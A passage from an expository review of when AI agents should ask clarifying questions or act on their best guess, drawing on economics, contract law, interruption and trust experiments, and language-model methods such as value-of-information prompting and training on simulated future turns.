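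Keepers are also one user in ten, but at that share the best rule for the folder never sacrifices their interests, because a keeper loses 27 times as much from deletion as a remover gains. In Park and colleagues' model, every wrong guess loses 1 point, whichever user it affects. An agent that maximises the average result across users will therefore protect a minority from serious harm but neglect its preferences in matters of taste, where each mistake is small. A thrifty user who gets an unaffordable plan every time has good reason to complain, though the problem wouldn't be visible in any single request.

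Silent guessing also makes results more alike. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who decide how much to tell an AI. The most typical users accept its default output. More unusual users tell it more about themselves, if they use it at all. As a result, the outputs are less varied than what people want, and users with uncommon tastes have to do more of the explaining.

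### Giving the worst-off more weight

A designer who finds this unfair can change what the rule maximises. Park and colleagues use a standard family of measures from economics:

W = 1/(1 − γ) × the expected sum, over all users, of U^(1 − γ)

The parameter γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, the measure ranks policies by the total of everyone's utilities. As γ approaches 1, it ranks them by the product of those utilities, and as γ grows without limit, by the utility of the worst-off users alone. A larger γ gives more weight to a point gained by a user who has few. In the ten-item trip example, a γ of 0.7 is already enough to rank asking one question above any guess made without asking.

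Aversion to inequality also changes the guesses. At γ = 0 the agent caters only to the more likely cluster. With a higher γ it may hedge by planning some expensive activities and some cheap ones. Choosing randomly between two plans has no advantage, since Park and colleagues prove that some single response always does at least as well.

In the model, when p is small, the best number of questions rises at first as aversion to inequality increases, then falls back to zero. If the agent asked all n questions, everyone would be equal with a utility of 0, because the questions would use up the whole benefit. That explains why the agent shouldn't ask all n questions, but not why it should ask none.

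The reason is that the measure scores each user's actual result, including bad luck, and as γ grows, the number of users who end up with 0 matters more. With equal clusters, ten preferences and p = 0.1, a silent agent that guesses five "yes" and five "no" is wrong about everything for roughly 6 users in a million. If it asks a question first, each of the two possible answers leaves one combination of remaining preferences that is the exact opposite of its guess, so about 12 users in a million end up with 0. Each further question, up to the fifth, doubles that number.

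This idea of fairness is strange because it gives up a large improvement for a disadvantaged tenth of users to spare a few very unlucky people, who may belong to either group. A designer could instead compare the two groups' average results and maximise the lower one. In the table, that designer would ask one question, because asking two would leave both groups below 8.1. Park and colleagues state that they measure realised outcomes, and their finding that the best number of questions eventually falls depends on that choice.

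They also tried the idea on data from 5,000 people who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as "yes" and the other eight as "no". A decision tree set the order of the questions, and the agent learned the first k answers and filled in the rest with the most likely values. Each question carried a penalty of 0.3 instead of 1. Asking fewer than three questions didn't improve average utility, and asking four was best. The best number was nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10.

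The later fall doesn't appear here because each question takes only 0.3 off the score, so asking about everything leaves each user with 7, not 0. But the rise is less convincing than it looks. Everyone in the data has exactly two favourites, so nine answers already determine the tenth, and asking the last question just loses 0.3. And an agent that asked nothing and guessed "no" ten times would be wrong twice for every user. Everyone would get 8, which is as equal as asking ten questions and one point higher.

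Such an agent would be useless to anyone ordering lunch, so it is a weakness of the measure that it counts a correct "no" as highly as a correct "yes". The experiment shows that, given one way of filling in the gaps, the best number of questions can depend on how much a designer dislikes inequality, but it doesn't show that fairness requires a long questionnaire. Sometimes it is fairer to choose an action that suits everyone tolerably well, such as archiving the folder.

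Park and colleagues acknowledge assuming that their agent knows the distribution of users' wishes perfectly and that every user finds a question equally tiresome. The second assumption matters for fairness because, if thrifty travellers are also the ones typing on an old phone during a break at work, a question meant to help them burdens them more than anyone else.

### A default or a forced choice

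Economists have studied a similar choice in pensions, where an employer must decide what happens to staff who say nothing. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) used records from a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k) retirement savings plan. Then the company moved enrolment to a telephone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan. The company made the change for administrative convenience and didn't expect it to affect how many people joined.

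After three months, 69 per cent of the employees who had to return the form had enrolled, compared with 41 per cent of those who had to call. The gap was still 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. Those who had to call took thirty months to reach 69 per cent. Having to decide early doesn't seem to have made people careless, since they chose savings rates much like those the others had reached thirty months after joining.

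The comparison isn't a randomised trial. The company improved other features of the plan at the same time, which should have raised enrolment in the second group, so Carroll and colleagues regard 28 points as a lower bound. They couldn't separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone.

Holding up the task to ask a clarifying question is like making employees choose whether to join a pension, while archiving and inviting correction is like leaving them out unless they sign up. If the two groups of employees wanted the same things, only about 59 per cent of those who would have joined when made to choose had joined unprompted after three months. Archiving first is as good as asking if 59 per cent of removers reply, though the match between the two figures is a coincidence. Replying "delete them" is much easier than arranging a pension, so a larger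 share of removers should respond, but a designer shouldn't assume that nearly all will.

Making the reply easy probably matters more than reminding people. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees of another company who had not enrolled and who were sent a survey about retirement saving. Of the 123 who answered, and so must have thought about the subject, 3.3 per cent enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of the others. Only four of those who answered enrolled, so a modest effect is still possible. By contrast, employers who simplified enrolment, for example with a prepaid card that had the choices already filled in, raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. An agent's report should likewise include a button that deletes the archived files.

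Carroll and colleagues also ask which arrangement is best in theory. In their model, an employee has an ideal savings rate and suffers a loss in every period spent away from it, proportional to the square of the distance. Changing the rate takes more effort on some days than on others, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet day. But people also give too much weight to the present and may put the task off for too long. Those at a middling distance from their ideal can suffer most. Their loss in each period is too small to make them act, and they would be better off with a default so bad that they changed it at once.

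The best arrangement depends on how much people differ and how badly they procrastinate:

- If people want similar things and procrastinate little, the default should lie in the middle of what they want.
- If they differ a lot but procrastinate only mildly, it should lie towards one end. People far from it then act quickly, and those near it can wait.
- If they procrastinate badly, a forced choice is best, even when their wishes differ only a little.

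A good default isn't always the one that the fewest people change. In the folder case, the agent could move the files to a hidden archive or to a desktop folder called "Waiting to be deleted". Users who want the files gone are more likely to deal with the desktop folder because they see it every day, and the files are just as safe there for users who want to keep them. The hidden archive might get fewer replies only because being slightly short of disk space for years doesn't bother the first group enough to respond.

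Forced choice is also less suitable when the person choosing knows less than whoever would set the default. Employees often read the company's default investment fund as advice, and there is evidence that planners choose investments better than ordinary households do. Carroll and colleagues therefore favour a default for investments and see forced choice as better suited to the savings rate, which people understand better. Similarly, an agent should pick the compression format itself and, if it asks anything, ask whether the user wants the files.

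The pension analogy fails for people who don't answer. Only 5 per cent of employees failed to return the form, probably because it came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department chased the rest. A user can simply close the window. The model doesn't let people leave without choosing, so it makes forced choice look better than it would be for an agent with a new user. Employees could also change the pension default later, even if they had lost some savings by then. If the agent deletes by default, a user who wanted to keep something but was slow to say so can't get it back.

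### Defaults that make people speak

If a contract doesn't cover a dispute, a court fills the gap with a default rule. The obvious choice is the term that most parties would have agreed on, called a *majoritarian default*. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party doesn't want, to give that party a reason to raise the issue before signing. They called this a *penalty default*.

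Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill's crankshaft broke, and the owners sent it to engineers as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle for longer. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the mill's lost profits, because it could not have foreseen them. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has to say so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers were liable for everything, they would have to negotiate exemptions with all their ordinary customers. Another example comes from American sales law, where a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can work one out.

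Deleting the folder is the majoritarian default, because most users who send the request want it deleted. It is also a penalty default for users who want to keep a copy, since they must add "but keep a copy" to avoid it. If the agent archives the folder instead, users who want it gone have to say so. Deletion takes less effort from users overall, because few want a copy, but it is the better rule only if nearly all of those few know that the agent deletes by default.

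Penalty defaults transfer badly to a first meeting, mainly because they work on people who know the rule, such as merchants with lawyers or customers who send goods every week. A stranger doesn't know how the agent handles an unclear message, so a harsh default punishes them without prompting them to say more. A milder default can still work. An agent that leaves the folder alone and replies "Tell me whether to delete or store these" is like a court that won't enforce a contract without a quantity. A user who stays silent loses a little, but the reply lets them learn the rule in time to respond.

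Ayres and Gertner also considered people who withhold information on purpose. A customer with a lot at stake may hide this to get the ordinary price, and a penalty default removes the advantage of hiding it. Users of an agent rarely have such a motive, because the agent isn't bargaining with them. They leave things out because writing takes effort or because they didn't foresee the misunderstanding. A penalty that users know about can motivate them to write more, but it doesn't help them foresee misunderstandings.

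Lawyers disagree about whether courts use penalty defaults. Eric Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* and Ayres's reply, *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*, both appeared in the *Florida State University Law Review* (Volume 33, Issue 3, 2006). The dispute matters less to a software designer, who can write such a rule even if no judge has.

A designer must also decide what a user has to do to opt out of the default. Ayres, in *Regulating Opt-Out*, calls the legal counterpart an altering rule and argues that it should take account of the effort of opting out, the losses from various kinds of error, and harm to other people. In the folder case, mistaken replies of "delete them" from one keeper in twenty lowered the value of archiving first by about 0.55. The agent could require users to type the folder's name before it deletes anything permanently. If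 this takes each remover another 0.5 points of effort, the average falls by 0.45. The extra step is then just worthwhile if it prevents all those mistakes, but not if only one keeper in a hundred would have made the mistake.

Harm to others can justify a stricter requirement than users would choose for themselves. If colleagues share the folder, a user who wants to delete it and quickly types its name correctly to confirm may still be deleting files that a colleague wants to keep.

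## When people ask, and what questions and early mistakes cost them

The comparisons of asking with acting have mostly used an assumed loss to the user of 2 points per question, and the abandonment model used an assumed tendency of annoyed users to leave. Experiments have measured parts of both. Other experiments have measured when people themselves choose to ask, which gives a standard for judging an agent's questions.

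### The bar and the kitchen

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran two experiments in which people imagined themselves as the helper. In one, 125 people read scenes like the one with the bartender and chose whether to reply with a full list of drinks, a partial list or a question. In some scenes the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and in others the customer was almost certain to want one of them. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind.

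When there were eight drinks in all, people asked more often if the customer's taste was unclear. When there were four, unclear taste made no credible difference to how often they asked, and they more often listed every drink instead. Asking a question doesn't help much when the list is short, as with the archive.

The paper explains this with expected regret. In its model, the helper first decides whether to ask. If R is the expected regret of the best reply available without asking, the probability of asking is

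P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c)))

Here c is the regret at which the helper asks half the time, and τ sets how sharply the probability of asking rises around that point. A helper who doesn't ask chooses among the replies, favouring those with higher expected utility.

A list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus a penalty for its length. The fitted penalty was 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four, with c at 0.18 and τ at 3.6. With eight drinks and an unclear taste, the full list is the best reply, R is 0.32, and the model's helper asks about 62 per cent of the time. When the taste is nearly certain, listing only the likely kind is better, R falls to 0.17, and the helper asks 49 per cent of the time. With four drinks, the full list is best whether or not the taste is clear, so the helper asks 44 per cent of the time in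 either case. Versions of the model that left out either the penalty or the uncertainty predicted people's choices significantly worse.

The other experiment used instructions, which are closer to the folder example. 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Mistakes ranged from trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, to serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

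| Change in the scene | Rating of asking | Rating of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| From one possible reading to two | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From two readings to three | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| From a cheap mistake to a costly one | +4.5 | −6.6 |

People's ratings of asking seem to follow a simple rule, "if unsure, ask", more than a calculation of expected regret. A guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three, so expected regret rises by a third, yet people were no more inclined to ask. Expected regret is also the chance of a mistake multiplied by its severity, so a second reading should raise the rating of asking far more when the mistake is a broken door. It raised the rating by 21.2 points in scenes with serious mistakes and by nearly as much, 18.6 points, in scenes with minor ones. The rule alone can't explain why more serious mistakes raised the rating by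 4.5 points, but that effect is small and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 to 8.5.

Tsvilodub and colleagues reply that a soft threshold for asking, as in their model, would produce the flat pattern. This explanation works if two cabinets are already enough to put most people above the threshold. But they fitted the model only to the bar experiment, so applying the explanation to instructions is still conjecture.

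Neither experiment shows what people would do with the folder. Two equally plausible cabinets mean a 50 per cent chance of error, and the folder's one-in-ten chance falls in the untested gap below that. People in the bar experiment asked less when they were nearly certain, so they may well ignore small doubts, which is dangerous when the doubt is about deleting something permanently.

The paper suggests that c can be read as the cost of asking. If satisfying the user is worth 10, as in the folder table, a c of 0.18 corresponds to 1.8 points, close to the assumed 2. This agreement means little because the experiments never varied how troublesome a question was. The participants also played the bartender, so c reflects a helper's reluctance to ask rather than a customer's annoyance at being asked.

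### Free questions that people don't use

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied the same choice over a whole game. In their version of Battleship, a captain hunts for ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid, and a partner who can see the ships answers questions with yes or no. On each turn the captain either asks or shoots, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots per game, and questions don't count as moves.

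Forty-two people played 126 games. They averaged about eight questions per game, asking several early and keeping some for later. Some players alternated between asking and shooting, while others gathered information before firing. Pairs who asked more also aimed better, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that asking improved their aim, because keener players may both ask more and aim better. Still, free information shouldn't hurt a rational player, and people left nearly half of it unused. One plausible reason is that inventing a question and waiting for the reply take effort, which doesn't affect the score.

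GPT-5, the strongest of the three language models in this test, also asked about eight questions. The weaker Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to use them all at the start. Nearly a fifth of its questions could not have told it anything new. The paper's remedy is a rule that looks one turn ahead. The captain asks if

0.95 × (chance of a hit after the answer) > chance of a hit now

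If the best shot has a 50 per cent chance now and an answer would raise that to 60 per cent on average, the left side is 0.57, which is more than 0.5, so the captain asks. If the chance is already 80 per cent and an answer would raise it only to 83, the captain shoots. The rule led the weaker models to spread their questions over the game, much as people do. Giving them more informative questions hardly improved their aim, because they made poor use of the answers. With better questions, shots and timing combined, Llama-4-Scout beat the human players' results about 82 per cent of the time.

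In the game, the human partners answered 92.5 per cent of questions correctly, even though they could see the board. If users were also wrong about the folder 7.5 per cent of the time, the value of asking would fall from 3.6 to 2.52, only just above the assumed penalty of 2 for asking. People probably report their own wishes more reliably than positions on a grid, but assuming they never make mistakes is clearly too optimistic.

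### What an interruption costs

A question is more disruptive when it arrives at a bad moment. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 16 people edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. Sometimes a full-screen window appeared with a news paragraph, and they had to pick a headline for it before going on. Some windows appeared between two steps of the task, such as after a correction to the text, and others in the middle of a step, such as during the video.

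People rated their annoyance 56 per cent higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best ones, and their frustration 49 per cent higher. They also judged the program less respectful of their work. Interruptions at the best moments were not significantly more annoying than no interruptions, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

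Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, even found that interruptions sped people up. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, answered emails as the personnel manager of a craft supply company, while a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message. Leaving out the time spent on the interruptions themselves, a block of emails took about 20.5 minutes with interruptions and 22.8 without. The interrupted participants made no more errors. They did write somewhat shorter emails, and their ratings of stress rose from 6.9 to above 9 on a 20-point scale. (The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption can't come from this experiment, in which a whole uninterrupted block took about that long.)

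The supervisor's questions about personnel matters were no less disruptive than those about hot dogs for the company party. An agent therefore can't assume that a question will cause little disruption just because it's about the user's work. But the supervisor's questions didn't help anyone finish an email, whereas an agent's question helps with the request the user has just made.

The evidence on interruptions is also inconsistent. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (2010) reports the reverse of both findings. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, attributes such conflicts partly to differences in the timing of interruptions.

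An agent is less likely to interrupt the user if it asks its questions at the start. A user who has just typed "clear out this folder" has finished a thought and is still looking at the screen, but may not be a minute later. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did while an agent built a web page or generated a video. The typical wait was 76 seconds. With the ordinary interface, people left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits, so a late question would have interrupted something else nearly half the time.

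The possibility of a question can also distract users. Six of the 16 participants described interrupting other activities to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. An agent could prevent this by asking everything at the start and saying that it needs nothing more, but not if its later questions depend on what it finds.

### The fourteenth question

Most of these experiments measure questions one at a time, but an agent's user may face a long series. *The Decision Packet* (2026) describes an agent that checked the writer's websites for broken links. The agent fixed the obvious ones, then asked fourteen separate questions, stopping work after each until he replied. All the questions were legitimate, but he says most of the effort went into recalling which page was at issue, what the alternatives were and how the choice fitted the rest of the work. Fourteen questions listed together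 on one page would require less of this recall than fourteen spread over an afternoon.

His subtitle names the other danger, "rubber-stamping", or approving requests without reading them. Psychologists call the underlying process *habituation*: people respond less to a signal that they have met many times. One person's account can't show how quickly it sets in, and the interruption experiments didn't test it. The folder shows why the rate matters. Suppose that a share h of all users approve deletion unread, and everyone else answers correctly. Removers lose nothing by this, but a keeper who approves unread loses 108, so asking is worth

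3.6 − 10.8h

before its cost. At a cost of 2, archiving becomes the better choice once about 15 per cent of users approve unread. At one user in three, the question is worth nothing even if it costs nothing. A new user has not yet grown used to this agent's prompts, but may bring the habit from other programs.

### Showing the choices afterwards

An agent can also choose without asking and then show the user what it decided. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who has an agent price aquarium tickets for a class. The teacher confirms that the price matches the website and has the agent buy the tickets. At the entrance there is a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. The teacher could have corrected the assumption in seconds but had no reason to suspect it.

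To test a remedy, the University of Washington team showed 48 people with some knowledge of statistics the results of an AI's data analysis. Each person saw one analysis for one question and three or nine for another, based on different defensible choices. The team measured how far each person's estimate moved towards an extreme result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given it a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered this weight by 0.28 on average, a large effect. The design explains part of this drop, because the single analysis was always extreme and the sets of three or nine included the median.

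When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative to the agent's choices. This weakens the case for relying on users to correct the agent. If an agent reports "I have archived these" and gets no reply, the user may be content, or may not have realized that the agent could have done something else. The agent can tell the user about the alternative by adding "tell me if you want them deleted for good."

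People took 138 seconds longer to review the fuller display and found it more demanding, though two thirds preferred it. A ten-second clarifying question takes much less time, but the display covers many choices at once. Going from three analyses to nine brought smaller gains and slightly less of the mental effort associated with learning, so a few alternatives are probably enough.

Pu and colleagues tried a lighter version while the agent was still working. Their tool, Sidecar, is a chat panel beside the main conversation that lists decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people used the agent with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent 13 per cent of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35 per cent without it, and felt less distracted. Six spotted an unwanted decision before the agent had finished. But their median rating of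 mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

Participants opened only 40 per cent of the cards, although they could read the gist without opening them. Some cards concerned choices the user didn't want to make. A designer without a coding background saw notes about an algorithm, but she would rather have known where the agent got its fonts. The increase in mental demand may shrink with practice, since everyone was learning the tool during a single session. The appeal may fade too, since five participants mentioned its novelty. The study tested the panel as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the listed decisions from that of having a second chat.

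### After the first mistake

The best-known evidence on early errors comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers and predict how well business students had done, using facts from their applications. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

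People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. This pattern held across five studies with nearly 2,400 people. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) qualify this in *Algorithm appreciation*, where they argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two papers needn't conflict, because Dietvorst and colleagues had suggested that people may trust an algorithm until they see it err. If so, a new user may start with more trust than the agent has earned and lose it at the first visible mistake. Trust also depends on the task. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Deciding what to keep in a folder is arguably closer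 to taste than to forecasting.

The loss of trust may also be avoidable. In three further studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This favours actions that a user can correct, though adjusting a forecast in advance differs from repairing a mistake afterwards.

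None of these experiments measures how many more people leave for good after an early error, which the theory depends on. The participants saw a series of forecasts, not one mistake on a first request, and nobody compared an early mistake with the same mistake made later. The participants also had to choose a forecaster for ten rounds, whereas a disappointed user can give the agent easier work for a while and see how it does.

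The missing figure could easily change whether the agent should ask or act. Archiving first and inviting a correction was worth 8.9 points, and asking first 7.8. Suppose that a new user's later requests are worth 100 points, or about a dozen more folders. Archiving then loses its advantage if the share of users who leave is just 1.1 percentage points higher after having to correct the agent than after a question. If 5 per cent of users leave anyway, an experiment would need nearly 7,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The largest study by Dietvorst and colleagues had 1,036 participants, and the studies of AI agents had 16 and 48, but a company with a million new users could run the experiment in a week.

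## How language-model assistants estimate the value of asking

The folder calculation needs a complete list of user types, a probability for each and a value for every result. An assistant built on a language model starts with only a sentence from the user, which could have many meanings. Researchers have tried prompting a model to estimate the missing figures when the request arrives, and training the model beforehand on conversations that show when asking helps.

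### A calculation made of prompts

Dong and colleagues use prompts. Their agent works as follows:

1. It takes a list of things the user might want and prompts a language model for the probability of each.
2. The model writes a few closed questions, which offer a yes or no or a short list of choices.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible wish would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the wishes gives the probability of each answer.
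4. For each possible answer, the agent adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and prompts the model for new probabilities. It then finds the best act and its expected utility.
5. It averages these utilities over the answers, then subtracts the expected utility of the best act now and the cost of the question.
6. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

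The questions have to be closed because step 4 examines every possible answer, and an open question such as "What would you like done with these files?" could get any reply.

In the folder example, whether the agent asks depends on step 4. Suppose it considers asking "Shall I delete the files or store them?" and imagines the reply "delete them". The probability that the user is a remover should now be 1, but a language model has to make this number up and may give a slightly lower one. If it gives 0.99, the agent values the question at 2.61, which is more than the 2 it loses by asking, so it asks. If it gives 0.95, archiving still looks better than deleting, the question seems to be worth only 0.09, and the agent doesn't ask.

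### Animals, diseases, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal from a set of 100. In another, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. The stakes were higher for diagnosis, where a correct answer earned 10 points, compared with 1 for the animal. In the third, the agent predicted which of three flights a traveller would choose. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests such as "buy a t-shirt", from which the researchers had removed details like size and colour.

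They compared the method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model saw fit, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. These are the main results for GPT-4.1 on animals and diseases combined:

| | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if it costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 1% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
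| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always ask 20 (10 for diseases) | 87% | 78% | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information (set for 0.01) | 76% | 78% | 14.14 | 9.10 |

The scores match the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. The value-of-information agent beat the best confidence threshold, 14.14 to 11.49. Always asking the maximum number of questions did slightly better than the value-of-information agent when the penalty per question was close to zero, but choosing when to stop did better at the higher penalty.

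In two sample games, the agent that estimates the value of asking behaved differently depending on the stakes. When guessing an animal, it stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, while the agent with a 90 per cent threshold asked seventeen. When diagnosing a patient, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and got the diagnosis wrong, while the first agent still valued another question at 0.70 and went on to ask thirteen.

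Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. That count must treat some narrow losses as matches, such as 14.14 against 14.40. The clear losses came when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini on the combined games, the method led by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not expect to do worse than one that never asked, so this one probably overvalued its questions.

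The animal game suggests the same. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a reliable yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. An agent that looks only one question ahead should therefore value the first question at 0.01. Since each question subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, such an agent would never begin asking if it calculated exactly. In the sample game, the agent valued "Is the animal a mammal?" at 0.26. Its probabilities were apparently far too extreme, and this error made up for its failure to look further ahead. It is hard to count on the two errors cancelling out in a new task.

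Raising the stated cost of asking also had less effect than one might expect. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, the GPT-4.1 agent's questions per animal fell from 11.8 to 11.5, while the Gemini agent's fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

### Asking now or being corrected later

Dong and colleagues' agent has to get its final act right because the conversation ends there. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) for cases in which the user may correct the agent after it acts.

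In its question-answering tests, REVOIR has a model write five hypotheses about what the user wants, such as "wants the files gone to free up space". The model rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the ratings into weights that add up to 1. It then compares two values:

- asking: the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the effort of reading the question and writing the answer
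- acting: the expected value of the act itself, plus what the agent could gain by acting again after a correction, minus the effort of reading the act and writing the correction

REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value. To avoid simulating many users, it estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight. This shortcut is reasonable if the agent acts on its most probable hypothesis, but it would fail in the folder example. If the agent archives the files when the probability of a remover is 0.9, the shortcut puts the chance of a correction at 0.1, although nine users in ten have a reason to send one. The agent would greatly undervalue archiving first.

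The household test used a text simulation in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences for kinds of user it had seen examples of and 56.0 per cent for new kinds. A policy that other researchers had trained for this task reached 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without any examples of earlier users, REVOIR's scores fell by about seven percentage points, to 51.5 and 49.5 per cent. It still did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

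The household agent could not receive corrections, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions to study them. A simulated user had one meaning of each question in mind, and a language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. Among the methods tested with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections fell when the user could correct answers. The other methods asked at least as many questions as before and also received corrections.

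The gains in accuracy were smaller. When the conversation ended with the agent's answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.49 without asking anything and at best 0.55 with REVOIR. A version that took the majority decision of 20 sampled responses reached 0.56 but used more computation. An agent that started with the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62, so there was little room for any method to improve.

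REVOIR can also choose questions by information gain, if the agent is rewarded only for how certain it becomes. With corrections allowed, this variant's best score was slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation instead of 3.6. *CLAIM* (2026) uses information gain to build training data. It samples answers to an ambiguous request, groups those with the same meaning, and picks the clarifying question that most reduces the entropy over the groups.

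### Training on what happens after the question

Many language models learn from people's comparisons of two possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models not to ask. Raters never see what a question would have led to, so a complete answer that presumes too much looks better to them.

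One way to estimate the value of asking is to simulate the next two messages before comparing the replies. For a question that people had interpreted in several ways, a simulated user for each interpretation answers the model's clarifying question, and the model then gives its final answer. The preferred reply is the one that leads to the expected answer for the most simulated users, with a direct answer preferred in a tie.

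On 1,960 factual questions, a version of Llama 3 trained this way scored 36.5 out of 100 for finding the expected answers. The same model scored 30.9 when trained with ordinary single-reply preferences and 24.8 when it always answered directly. Both models trained to clarify asked a question every time. A Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask scored 24.3, while asking for clarification on the same share of questions, chosen at random, would have scored 23.4. The training therefore improved the models' clarifying questions much more than their decisions about when to ask.

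The comparison also leaves out the stakes, and it counts the burden on the user only in a tie. Deleting the folder satisfies nine users in ten and asking satisfies all ten, so this method would prefer asking no matter how tiresome the question was, even if a wrong deletion did hardly any harm.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards replies for their effect on several later turns. A simulated user continues the conversation, and the reward combines task success with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation. The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, solved 13.0 per cent of coding tasks and 16.5 per cent of maths problems, compared with 11.0 and 12.5 per cent for the original model when prompted to ask questions.

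Wu and colleagues then tried the model on a different set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4 per cent for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.3 per cent of the clear ones directly, while GPT-4o answered 95.6 per cent. If one request in ten is ambiguous, then in a thousand requests the trained model would ask about 53 useful questions and 249 needless ones, and GPT-4o would ask about 15 and 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed ambiguity does.

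A separate, smaller model can also ask the questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model to watch a customer-service agent and interrupt with a question when needed. The reward measures how much the answer raises the probability that the model assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal. It is zero for not asking and negative for a question that only distracts the model.

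Across five agents, this raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model nearly five times the size asked more than twice as often and slightly lowered the success rate. Allowing more questions helped only up to a point. With Qwen3-8B, the agent used in the detailed tests, success rose from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent, but telling the agent the user's full intentions at the start gave only 18 per cent. Most of its failures were not caused by missing information about what the user wanted, so clarifying questions could not have prevented them.

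### Two studies with real people

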